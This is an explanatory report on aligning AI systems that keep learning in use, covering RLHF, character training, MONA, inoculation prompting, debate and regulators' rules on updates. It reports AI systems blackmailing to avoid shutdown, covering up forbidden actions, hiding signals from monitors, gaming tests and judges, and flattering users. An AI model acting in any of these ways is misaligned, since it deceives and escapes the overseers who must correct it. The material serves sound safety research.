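A restriction on learning lasts only as long as somebody enforces it. Developers can instead leave the learning rule unrestricted and choose the objective it optimises, which is L in the formula θ' = θ − η∇L. They hope that a model with good values will behave well in situations nobody tested, and will keep those values as it learns. AI companies already rely heavily on this approach. But it does not limit how the weights can change, and a system that learns in use soon starts training on a different objective, which is to do its job well.

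### Learning from comparisons

Nobody can write a formula for a good answer, but people can usually say which of two answers they prefer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, turns those choices into a reward:

1. The model writes two answers to the same request, and a person picks the better one. The developer collects many such choices.
2. The developer trains a second network, called a reward model or preference model, to give higher scores to the answers people picked.
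3. The original model answers new requests, the reward model scores the answers, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely.

The reward model usually treats the difference between two scores as a prediction of what a person will choose:

P(person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Suppose CodeBot, an imaginary coding assistant, has finished a job but two tests still fail. Answer A mentions the failures and answer B says only that the work is done. The reward model scores A at 0.5 and B at 1.5, so it predicts a 27% chance that a person will prefer A. The person prefers A. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that choice, here −ln 0.27 = 1.31. If a gradient step could change the scores directly, with a learning rate of 1, it would raise A's score by 0.73 and lower B's by the same amount. The scores would then be 1.23 and 0.77,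 the prediction 61% and the loss 0.49. In practice the step changes the reward model's weights, which also changes the scores of similar answers, so the model can judge answers no person has read.

The reward model learns people's mistakes along with their good judgement, and the last stage of training can magnify those mistakes. Suppose the failing tests are hard to spot and 70% of raters choose B. The score gap that best fits their choices is ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 in B's favour. Training normally includes a KL penalty of strength β to keep the model near its starting point. The best balance of reward and penalty multiplies the original odds of B against A by e^(gap/β). With β = 0.2, that factor is about 69, so a model that initially gave the two answers equally often would end up giving B almost 99% of the time.

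### Values in writing

Comparisons leave the developer's values implicit, and many rules fit the same choices. If CodeBot's training rewards it for refusing to delete a backup, it might learn to protect users' work, to ask before doing anything irreversible, or just to avoid touching files with "backup" in the name. The developer can specify which of these they meant in a written statement.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its model Claude, and the company gives it a central role in training. A developer can use a statement like this in several ways. An AI judge can compare answers against it in place of human raters, as in constitutional AI. A model can write example answers and then revise them to fit the statement. The developer can also train the model on documents about the statement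 before teaching it how to behave. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* summarises a May 2026 experiment of this last kind, called Model Spec Midtraining. Teaching models the content of their specification improved how they generalised from later alignment training.

Character training is meant to give a model stable values and dispositions. It is the most important part of this approach for a system that keeps learning, because a developer can't write an example for every situation the system will meet.

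### Teaching Claude why

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes in unusual detail what works in such training. The research started from a failure seen in earlier tests, in which Anthropic had put models from several companies in fictional dilemmas and some, including Claude 4, blackmailed an engineer to prevent their own shutdown.

They traced the failure to a gap in Claude's safety training, which had consisted mostly of ordinary chats without tools. When working as an agent, Claude seemed to treat the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and behave like an AI character in one. In one test, the model misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Its good behaviour evidently depended partly on the Claude character and a familiar setting.

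The researchers first tried the obvious remedy, training on similar dilemmas. They generated thousands of scenarios in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, and kept the transcripts in which the AI did not act unethically. Training on these transcripts helped surprisingly little. The researchers then told the model that wrote the transcripts to think carefully about its role and to value openness and established rules, and removed those instructions before training. The resulting answers avoided the unethical action and also explained the ethics of the situation.

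Finally, they tried a quite different set of data, called "difficult advice", in which a user faces the dilemma and Claude only gives advice. In one transcript, a security architect for a power grid asks how much of the network the automated defences should be able to disrupt without a person's approval. Claude declines to pick a number, explains why that decision belongs to the people who run the grid, and suggests ways to speed up approval. The table gives the average rate of misaligned actions across three tests, which covered blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

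| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens of data | Misaligned actions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with the bad action avoided | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with the ethics explained | 30 million | About 3% |
| More of the same, with the ethics explained | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The wording of the advice mattered a great deal. As a last step in preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer while referring to the relevant part of the constitution. When the researchers skipped this step, the rate was 19%, so the advice had almost no effect without the rewriting.

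Kutasov and colleagues also used Anthropic's RLHF preference model to choose which of the plain transcripts to keep. It did worse than a language model that only checked whether the AI had taken the bait. They think the preference model was no better than Claude at recognising good behaviour in these situations. A reward model can predict which new answers people would prefer, but it can be badly wrong about situations that its training barely covered.

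Another set of experiments trained base models on documents written by Claude. These included imitation blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts that discussed the constitution, as well as stories about AIs behaving admirably. Training on more than 300 million tokens of this material cut the rate of blackmail from over 60% to 25%. A mixture with more emphasis on the stories cut it from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail and many described nothing more dramatic than a difficult conversation with a user. Some were meant to show good "mental health", such as setting boundaries and staying calm. The researchers are unsure whether this mattered or whether any stories about kind and ethical AIs would have done as well.

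### How far the training carries over

Training on similar dilemmas was inefficient and, worse, it lowered the rate of misbehaviour on the tests without lowering it on broader audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. A developer who trains on test scenarios therefore loses a warning sign and may gain little safety. Training on the advice data gave better results on both the tests and an older version of the audit.

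Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), also at Anthropic, was more pessimistic. He wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. By then, Claude and other AI systems had attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take.

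These two accounts are partly compatible. The 15% and 19% results in *Teaching Claude Why* are cases of training that generalised poorly, and Kutasov and colleagues say their audits can't rule out harmful behaviour in scenarios they never tried. They also provide evidence that some training data generalises much better than other data, and that a developer can find out which by testing the model in situations unlike those in its training. Lindsey's judgement probably deserves more weight as a description of deployed models, because Anthropic had used the improved methods in every production model since Opus 4.5 and still had incidents to investigate.

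The evidence is more encouraging for failures that developers already know how to measure. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents design training methods against ten such failures, including deception and flattery. The best methods still worked on a benchmark that the agents had not optimised for, in simulated multi-turn conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. But all ten failures had public benchmarks, and a system that learns for months may develop a fault that nobody has built a test for.

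### Rewarding a step before its results are known

Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat when training rewards cheating. A developer can usually deal with that by changing the reward, but only if someone notices the cheating. Cursor did this when its coding model Composer issued broken commands on purpose.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, try to remove the incentive for cheating that takes several steps, even when no overseer would recognise it. The name is short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The two kinds of training differ in what an action earns:

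- Ordinary reinforcement learning: reward now + expected later rewards
- MONA: reward now + approval

Approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful an action will be later, made without seeing what the action leads to. The agent can still learn long plans, but only those whose steps look sensible to the overseer at the time.

One of their experiments shows the difference. An agent on a small grid has to push a box into a hole. It gets a reward of 1 for each box that goes in and loses 0.01 for every step. A camera watches the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent can block the camera with one box and then collect the reward for both boxes. Suppose the honest route takes 10 steps and the route that blocks the camera takes 30. The honest route earns 1 − 0.10 = 0.90 and the other earns 2 − 0.30 = 1.70, so ordinary training teaches the agent to block the camera.

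Under MONA, the later rewards don't count towards the move that blocks the camera. The agent loses 0.01 in reward for that move and gains whatever approval the overseer gives it. An overseer who sees no reason to push a box there will give little approval, without needing to work out that the move is the start of a trick. In the experiment, the agent learned to push in a single box.

The other two experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from Google. In one, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. A judge checked that the tests were correct but not that they covered the problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, so that poor code would pass. It earned a high reward, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. MONA used the same rewards and judge. Its model earned less reward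 during training, but its code did better on the separate tests. Both models tried writing trivial tests during training, but only ordinary training reinforced this.

In the last experiment, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through its tone. It described a Welsh applicant's debts as very low, but for an English applicant with identical finances it wrote that there was very little money left over. The monitor almost never penalised these summaries. The model trained with MONA reached about the best score possible without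 using nationality, and changing the nationality on an application did not affect its decisions.

The approval must not depend on the task's outcome. When the researchers calculated approval by having a frozen copy of the model finish the task and scoring the result, the hidden signals came back, because the model learned to send them to the frozen copy. This rules out some of the easiest ways to automate approval.

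MONA also does nothing about cheating that takes only one step. A model can still flatter a user, write code that checks for the expected test cases and prints the right outputs, or try to mislead the overseer about whether a step is a good idea. Farquhar and colleagues note that a model may carry out a long deception that MONA does not reward, because of a character it picked up elsewhere in training.

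MONA lowers performance on anything that overseers do not understand. In a 2016 game against the champion Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo played a move, known as move 37, that top players first took for a blunder and later thought brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would have had great difficulty learning that move. Farquhar and colleagues therefore did not recommend MONA for the models of early 2025, and suggested better monitoring first. As a compromise, a developer can let a few later rewards count. In the grid experiment, when the researchers made the approval less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well. A range of horizons still let it do so without cheating, but when the horizon was too long, it blocked the camera.

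MONA's drawbacks may be greater for a system that learns on the job than these experiments suggest. Cursor trains Composer on how users react to its work, and those reactions are valuable largely because they depend on results. Strict use of MONA would replace them with an overseer's judgement of each step, made before its results are known. MONA also might not have prevented Composer's habit of putting off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because an overseer could easily have approved each question.

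### Learning less from flawed data

A developer may have to train a model on data that teaches both useful and harmful behaviour. Inoculation prompting is a way to have the model learn only the useful part. The developer adds an instruction to the training examples that asks for the harmful behaviour, trains on them as usual, and leaves the instruction out when people use the model.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, demonstrated the technique on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, using mathematics answers written in Spanish and entirely in capitals. After ordinary fine-tuning on these answers, the model answered unrelated questions in Spanish capitals too. When the training examples began with "You always speak in Spanish", the fine-tuned model answered in English, often in capitals. When they began with an instruction about capitals instead, it answered in Spanish and almost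 never used capitals.

The one-weight model gives some idea of why this might work. One step on the example that pairs the input 2 with the answer 10 raised its weight from 3 to 3.8. Now suppose that something outside the weight adds to the output during training, as an instruction might:

| Added during training | Output during training | Weight after the step | Output once the addition is gone |
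| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 6 | 3.8 | 7.6 |
| 2 | 8 | 3.4 | 6.8 |
| 4 | 10 | 3 | 6 |

When the addition supplies the whole answer, the loss is zero and the weight doesn't change. Tan and colleagues similarly suggest that when an instruction already produces the trait, the examples are less surprising, so training changes the model's general behaviour less. They don't consider this explanation complete.

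They also tried the method against emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow narrow training. The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced it for three datasets. One contained insecure code, another reward hacking, and the third only unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Instructions that did not describe the behaviour had little effect, even when their wording was otherwise similar. The models still learned the narrow behaviour, so one trained on insecure code continued to write it. That would be unacceptable in a product, though it is acceptable in an experiment on generalisation.

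*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025), a separate paper with the same main title, tested the method on smaller open models and four kinds of flawed data.

| Model | Flaw in the training data | Result of asking for the flaw during training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-2-7B | Code that passes only the test shown | Less cheating and more correct code |
| Llama-3-8B | Restaurant reviews that mention ambiance always score high | The best instruction recovered most of the lost accuracy |
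| Gemma-2B | Users who are always right about a mathematics problem | Most instructions reduced agreement with wrong users, usually with a small loss of skill |
| Qwen-2-7B | Persuasive but abusive replies to posts | Four of five instructions reduced the abuse |

In the coding test, two of the four instructions left the model better at writing correct code than before training, even though every training example showed cheating.

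The wording of the instruction can determine whether the method works. For the mathematics problems, telling the model to "behave" as if the user's solution was right worked much better than telling it to "respond" as if it was. Wichers and colleagues suggest trying candidate instructions on the model before training and picking the one that produces the most bad behaviour. In four of the five cases they examined, the amount of bad behaviour an instruction produced correlated with its later success, with coefficients between 0.57 and 0.90. In the fifth, no instruction produced any cheating before training, so the test couldn't help them choose.

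This creates a problem for models with good safety training, which may be harder to inoculate if they refuse to play a harmful role. In *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), the instructions often failed to produce either the narrow bad behaviour or the broad misalignment, perhaps because the models refused harmful requests. The researchers had to pick the best of ten rewordings, which told the model to play a "villainous and wicked advisor".

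An inoculated model may also still show the trait under particular conditions. Tan and colleagues found that the instruction "You write insecure code" could bring out broad misalignment in an inoculated model, even though the instruction wasn't used in training and mentions only insecure code. This resembles the earlier finding that a model can behave well on standard questions but misbehave when a prompt looks like its training data.

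### Steering along persona vectors

Another method from 2025 has the same purpose but acts on the model's internal activity, so it doesn't depend on the model following an instruction. A persona vector is a direction in that activity that corresponds to a trait such as malice or flattery. To find it, researchers prompt the model to show the trait and then to avoid it, average the activity in each case, and subtract one average from the other. They add the vector for the unwanted trait at every step of fine-tuning and stop when training ends. The added vector plays the same role as the 2 or the 4 in the table above.

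Runjin Chen and colleagues, who introduced the method, tested it on two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters and three traits: malice, flattery and making up facts. The method limited all three with little loss of general knowledge. Steering the model away from a trait after training also worked, but tended to reduce general ability more.

The later experiment removed directions linked to misalignment instead of adding them. This worked when applied to the model's activity but barely worked when applied to the weight updates. The result supports intervening on activity during training, though it doesn't show that adding a persona vector would work as well.

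The same logic works in reverse when the training data is good. Kutasov and colleagues put an instruction to stop at nothing before well-behaved answers, and the model's later behaviour improved more than it did without the instruction. In the one-weight model, this is like subtracting 2 from the output during training, which lowers it to 4. The error grows, so the training step moves the weight to 4.2 instead of 3.8.

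Both inoculation and steering require the developer to name the unwanted trait before training, which means guessing when the data comes from millions of users. A developer could always guard against a standard list of traits. Wichers and colleagues found no significant loss of the desired skills when they used inoculation on data without the flaw, although it made one model worse at following instructions. But they tested only supervised fine-tuning, whereas a loop like Cursor's uses reinforcement learning. A standard list also would not have included Composer's clarifying questions until somebody at Cursor had noticed them.

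### Whether the effects survive further learning

Kutasov and colleagues tested whether the effects of training on a constitution persist through reinforcement learning. They prepared four versions of a small Claude model. One had only general training. The other three were also trained on documents about the constitution, followed by general examples, examples of harmless behaviour, or answers to questions about the model's own values. All four then went through reinforcement learning. The versions trained on the constitution kept their advantage throughout, and reinforcement learning improved their behaviour further.

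That is good news, but the test was an easy one, because the researchers chose reinforcement learning tasks that reward harmless behaviour, as the earlier training had. Training during deployment rewards finished work and satisfied users, which will sometimes conflict with harmlessness. The experiment shows that a model can keep its character when its weights change, but not whether CodeBot would keep its character after six months of learning from users who complain about refusals.

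Results were worse when the further training was less favourable. Fine-tuning on harmless instructions weakened refusals in many models. Narrow training sometimes caused broad misbehaviour, though it barely changed the newest Qwen model. None of these experiments compared models with and without training from written values, so they can't show whether learning the reasons for a behaviour helps a model keep it.

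A more direct test would start with two copies of a model and train only one of them on the constitution documents and the advice data. Researchers would then fine-tune both on the same several months of customers' work, including work that rewards cutting corners, and compare them at intervals in situations unlike either kind of training. If the difference between them shrank steadily, developers would have to renew the character training, but if the difference lasted, the training would be closer to a permanent safeguard.

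Learning can also change a model's values when the model thinks about them, as in the earlier example of CodeBot deciding that its project must survive. Teaching a model the reasons behind its values could help by giving it a better account of them than it would make up on the spot, but it could also give the model more to dispute. Researchers could measure this by showing a model its written principles, letting it propose changes, giving the new version to a fresh copy, and repeating until the copies stop asking for changes. They could then train the model on its own conclusions and see whether its views stop changing. Written principles that change little in this process would be better candidates for a system that will go on learning.

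### Repeating character training

If the effects do fade, the developer can renew them. In the loop that Jackson and colleagues describe for Composer, the developer could add a short round of character training after computing new weights from users' sessions and before testing and releasing them. Character training would then again be the last thing to change the weights before each release, which it no longer is when a model learns continuously from its users.

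Regular character training could limit how far a trait drifts. Suppose each day's work moves a trait 1 unit away from where the developer wants it, and a daily round of character training removes 20% of the total displacement. Without the training, the trait moves 30 units in a month. With it, the displacement after each round levels off at 4 units, because a day's work raises it to 5 and the training brings it back to 4. If each round removed half the displacement, it would level off at 1 unit.

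Unlike a certified region, the extra character training sets no fixed boundary. If the work pushes twice as hard, the displacement levels off at twice the distance. For any trait that character training doesn't affect, the displacement grows as it would without the extra training. There may be many such traits, since efforts to shape Claude's character often work only in narrow contexts.

How much good behaviour a short round of training can restore seems to depend heavily on the data. Shao and colleagues tried brief safety training after a model's self-training, and it barely helped, but the 3 million tokens of advice in *Teaching Claude Why* removed nearly all of the measured misbehaviour. Dubiński and colleagues found that even good data may leave misbehaviour that appears only on certain prompts.

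Repeating the character training makes it especially important to keep it separate from the tests. If each round used dilemmas similar to those in the release tests, the model would pass every time, whatever had happened to the rest of its behaviour. The developer would need a changing set of test situations that never went into training. It would also have to check that the character training had not erased what the model had just learned at work, and a five-hour cycle leaves little time for either task.

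## Human oversight of training and of each update

Developers who let a model learn from its users still need people to judge the behaviour that training rewards and to decide whether each updated model may go into use. If people misjudge the behaviour, the model learns the wrong lesson, and approving the update then gives every user a model that behaves badly.

### Judging work that is hard to check

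RLHF magnifies raters' mistakes, and even MONA, which removes some incentives to cheat, relies on an overseer who can recognise a sensible step. A rater can tell in five minutes whether an answer is clear and confident, but may need hours to find out whether a long program handles every input. If raters approve whatever looks right, training will produce more work that looks right but may be wrong.

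Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave people 3 to 10 minutes to judge models' answers to questions about long stories and their solutions to programming problems. After RLHF, the models were no better at either task, but the rate at which people approved wrong answers rose by 24.1% for the stories and 18.3% for the programs.

The study is weaker evidence than it first appeared. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, an ICLR blog post, reports that the study's training code cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of examples no longer contained the answer. The reward model was never given the stories, so it could reward only plausibility. When the critics supplied the full stories and used a newer model, RLHF raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They re-ran only one of the experiments and did not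 repeat the part with human judges. They also accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead. It is still uncertain how strongly ordinary RLHF has this effect.

AI can help people judge, but the kind of help matters. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) compared how accurately paid raters and an AI fact-checker assessed 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time and the AI 87.7%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of raters was right 71.3% of the time. Sending only those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

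The researchers then gave raters several versions of an AI assistant to help with the difficult sentences. Raters who saw the AI's verdict along with its reasoning or confidence tended to follow the verdict even when it was wrong. Search results and quotations from web pages worked better, raising individual raters' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI's verdict was right, and they did not lower it where the verdict was wrong. With this help, overall accuracy reached 91.3%.

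As raters gained experience, their unaided accuracy rose, reaching 82.7% in a later round. By then the quotations no longer helped, and the fullest version of the assistant made raters less accurate. A developer who adopts a method like this would have to keep checking that it works.

### Critique and debate

Quotations help because a rater can check them one at a time. Debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, applies the same idea to questions that the judge could not answer alone. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge picks the winner. The hope is that a lie is harder to defend than to expose. If CodeBot claims that its program sorts every list correctly, its opponent needs to find only one list that it sorts incorrectly, and the judge can run the program on that list.

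*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 507 people and ten little-known scientific and technical subjects. The judges chose between two statements before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a comparison group, where a single AI argued for one answer, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change small enough to be due to chance.

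That favours debate, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The group also started below 50%, so some of the gain may come from people giving up a false belief without learning much. Pooling several judges' votes, weighted by confidence, helped more, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting the judges discuss the debate afterwards added nothing.

Debate had mixed effects on the accuracy of AI judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop may be due to chance, and the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. These mixed results are a problem for fast training loops, which would have to rely on AI judges for most of their decisions.

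*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for such differences. In its version of debate, one model proposes an answer to a programming or logic problem and a critic says whether it agrees. Debate helped in three of five pairings of models, where the share of wrong answers that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. Approving wrong answers is the most damaging error in training because it rewards flawed work.

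In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judges also did much less checking of their own once they had a critique to read. Elasky and colleagues suggest testing for both problems before relying on debate. They also found that a single critique without rebuttals gave nearly all the benefit, so the method can be used with less work. Five pairings are too few to support a general rule.

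### Debate as part of training

A judge that does well on a fixed set of debates may do worse when models train against it. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on mathematics problems. The judge was the smaller Flash Lite, which did not have the right answers. The model being trained played both solver and critic, and the judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes favoured the solver, the solver's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25.

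Without a critic, the solver learned to manipulate the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained text that impersonated the judge or a critic, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. Adding a critic kept accuracy near its peak for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic, compared with 72.6% without one and 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the last two.

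The stability probably matters more to a developer than the extra two points, because without the right answers nobody can tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

However, the critic learned to manipulate the judge. In early experiments it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, so the researchers limited critiques to 150 words. When they weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations from the solver's work. A rebuttal from the solver partly made up for the weaker judge. Kenton and colleagues think that critics will learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. They also expect judging to be harder outside mathematics, where a persuasive argument may contain no definite error.

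Scoring the judge's verdicts can also miss a debate's influence on how the judge interprets evidence. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that a debate can have this influence even when every statement in it is true and the verdict is right. For example, a debater could keep choosing true stories in which asking for permission delayed a project. The judge might decide each case correctly and still become too willing to let agents act without asking.

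Cursor's training loop for Composer turns users' reactions into rewards, but it has no critic to review the proposed edits. Showing a short critique beside each edit might help users notice bad code before they accept it, and would be easy to try. Developers would need to check that users did not simply start following the critic's judgment.

### Approving an update

Even with good judges, training can go wrong in ways that show only in the finished model. A careful developer would put each new version of CodeBot through these steps:

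1. Log what went into the update: the sessions, rewards and settings that produced it. Keep the previous checkpoint.
2. Test the new checkpoint against the current one and against the last version that people reviewed thoroughly.
3. Release it to a small share of users, chosen at random.
4. Watch how it behaves, and compare those users' sessions with everyone else's.
5. Release it to all users, or go back to the previous checkpoint.

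Rolling back restores the old weights but does not undo what the model did in the meantime. If a bad version of CodeBot wrote notes, saved tools or changed a customer's code, the restored version will keep using them. So the log must also record which version wrote what.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had most of these steps in place when it released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

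The update combined several changes, including fresher data, new ways of using memory, and an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

The standard tests generally looked good, but none of them measured flattery. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small group of users and compares their reactions with those of other users. The group liked the new version. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company relied on the test results and released the update.

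The A/B test was a poor check on this update because it measured users' approval, much as the new reward did. A model trained to win that approval will tend to do well on such a test. The testers instead judged the model against OpenAI's written guidelines, under which its models should not be sycophantic. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company had deployed a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it".

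The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached all users on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

Afterwards, OpenAI said it would test for flattery and treat faults such as deception or an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a release, even without firm numbers. This is sensible, because people had noticed the problem before any measurement showed it. But it will work only if the people who approve releases are willing to delay a version that users like.

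### How much time is left for review

OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. Cursor can release a new Composer checkpoint as often as every five hours. The table uses an illustrative assumption of 40 hours of work for a proper human review.

| Pace of updates | Time between updates | Updates per year | Hours of review per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, 2024–25 | 73 days | 5 | 200 |
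| Monthly | 30 days | 12 | 480 |
| Weekly | 7 days | 52 | 2,080 |
| Daily | 24 hours | 365 | 14,600 |
| Composer at its fastest | 5 hours | 1,752 | 70,080 |

The workload in the last row would require 39 full-time reviewers, each working 1,800 hours a year. A rich company could hire them, but they would still have less than five hours to review each checkpoint, because collecting the data and computing the new weights take up part of the cycle.

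Some problems also take time to appear. OpenAI needed about three days to recognise GPT-4o's flattery. At its fastest pace, Cursor would have released 14 more checkpoints of its Composer model in that time, each trained on users' reactions to the one before.

Rare behaviour is harder still to catch. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one example of something that happens once in 10,000 sessions, a developer needs about 30,000 sessions. If the users trying a new checkpoint produce 2,000 sessions an hour, collecting that many takes 15 hours, and a person or an automated monitor then has to recognise the bad session among them.

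Frequent updates do leave engineers fewer possible causes to investigate when something goes wrong, because each update changes less. For example, by simply counting how often Composer edited code, Jackson and colleagues noticed that it was putting off risky edits.

If reviewing each update took a week, Cursor would have to either pause training or use older data. Jackson and colleagues want each update to learn from sessions with the current model, because training on an older model's sessions makes it easier to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

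A compromise would be to run automatic tests on every checkpoint and have people review one a week in depth, comparing it with the last one they approved. If the new checkpoint failed, the developer would return to the approved one and lose up to 33 updates. Users would still be using unreviewed versions for up to a week, so this would suit a coding assistant better than a medical device.

Review may get harder as Cursor develops the method. Users now usually react within an hour of an edit, but Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work alone for several hours. Some reactions would then arrive after a newer checkpoint had replaced the one that did the work. Cursor is also exploring versions for particular organisations. A hundred such versions, each updated every five hours, would produce 175,200 checkpoints a year.

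### Planned changes to medical devices

Regulators of medical devices met this problem before makers of chatbots did. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally reviews a device before it goes on sale, and a significant change may require another review. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) describes a way for makers of devices that use AI to get approval for future changes in advance. The guidance is not legally binding, but it tells makers what the agency expects. A December 2024 version from the FDA sets out the plan's three parts:

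- a description of the specific changes that the maker intends to make;
- a protocol for making them, which covers data, retraining, testing and how updates reach users;
- an assessment of their benefits and risks.

Suppose a company sells software that looks for skin cancer in photographs. Its plan might allow retraining every three months on images from new cameras, provided the software still finds at least 92% of cancers in a fixed set of test images, on both light and dark skin. The company could release each version that passes this test without a new submission to the FDA. It would need a new submission if it wanted the software to diagnose eczema as well.

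According to the National Law Review, plans for changing AI medical devices can cover changes the software makes automatically as well as those that need a person's approval. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) write in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that a plan must assess the changes together as well as individually. A similar requirement might have helped OpenAI, whose changes to GPT-4o looked harmless individually.

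This approach works because the maker can say in advance what will change and how to measure success. CodeBot's developer could write such a plan for learning a new software library, but not for "whatever users teach it", because nobody could list the changes or choose the tests.

### The EU's rules for systems that keep learning

The EU's AI Act uses a similar idea. It imposes its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and their providers must show that they meet the requirements before putting them on the market. The Act deals with later learning in three ways:

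- **Feedback loops.** Article 15 covers systems that keep learning in use. Developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence what the system learns next.
- **Substantial modification.** A provider must repeat the assessment after a change that the first one did not foresee, if the change affects compliance or alters the system's purpose.
- **Planned changes.** For a system that keeps learning, changes that the provider set out and documented in the first assessment do not count as substantial.

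If a recruitment tool ranks graduates of one university highly, the company will hire more of them, and next year's data will contain more successful employees from that university. Retraining on that data would create a feedback loop that strengthens the preference, whether or not it was justified.

These duties did not yet apply in late 2026 because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, had postponed them. It came into force on 27 July 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the date for recruitment and the other listed uses moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* page of an independent guide to the Act describes a 12-month delay, to 2 August 2028.

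It is often unclear which changes are substantial. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels research centre CERRE, considers a company that regularly retrains its recruitment tool on the last twelve months of applications. The data is of the same kind as before, but the tool's accuracy may shift between demographic groups. In another example, the vendor replaces the language model inside the tool with a newer one. Whether a change is substantial depends partly on whether it was foreseen in the first assessment, so providers have a reason to describe future changes broadly. The EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on the question in June 2026.

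Approving each system separately can also miss problems between systems. CERRE describes a hospital where one AI system scores patients' risk before surgery, and others use the score to suggest doses of anaesthetic and to set alarms on the ward. The maker of the scoring system recalibrates it under an approved plan, and its accuracy improves. But the other systems were tested with the old scores, so the ward alarms may now miss patients whose condition is getting worse, even though every maker has followed its plan.

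These rules fit general-purpose systems poorly. A chatbot or coding assistant has no single intended purpose, so it usually has no high-risk assessment to serve as a baseline. No matter how much CodeBot learned, it would probably fall outside the high-risk rules unless somebody used it for a listed purpose.

### Proposals for systems that learn all the time

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes four measures that could help fill this gap, though it says none is fully developed. Three are the drift limits, update logs and separate stable and changeable parts described earlier, and the fourth is continuous certification.

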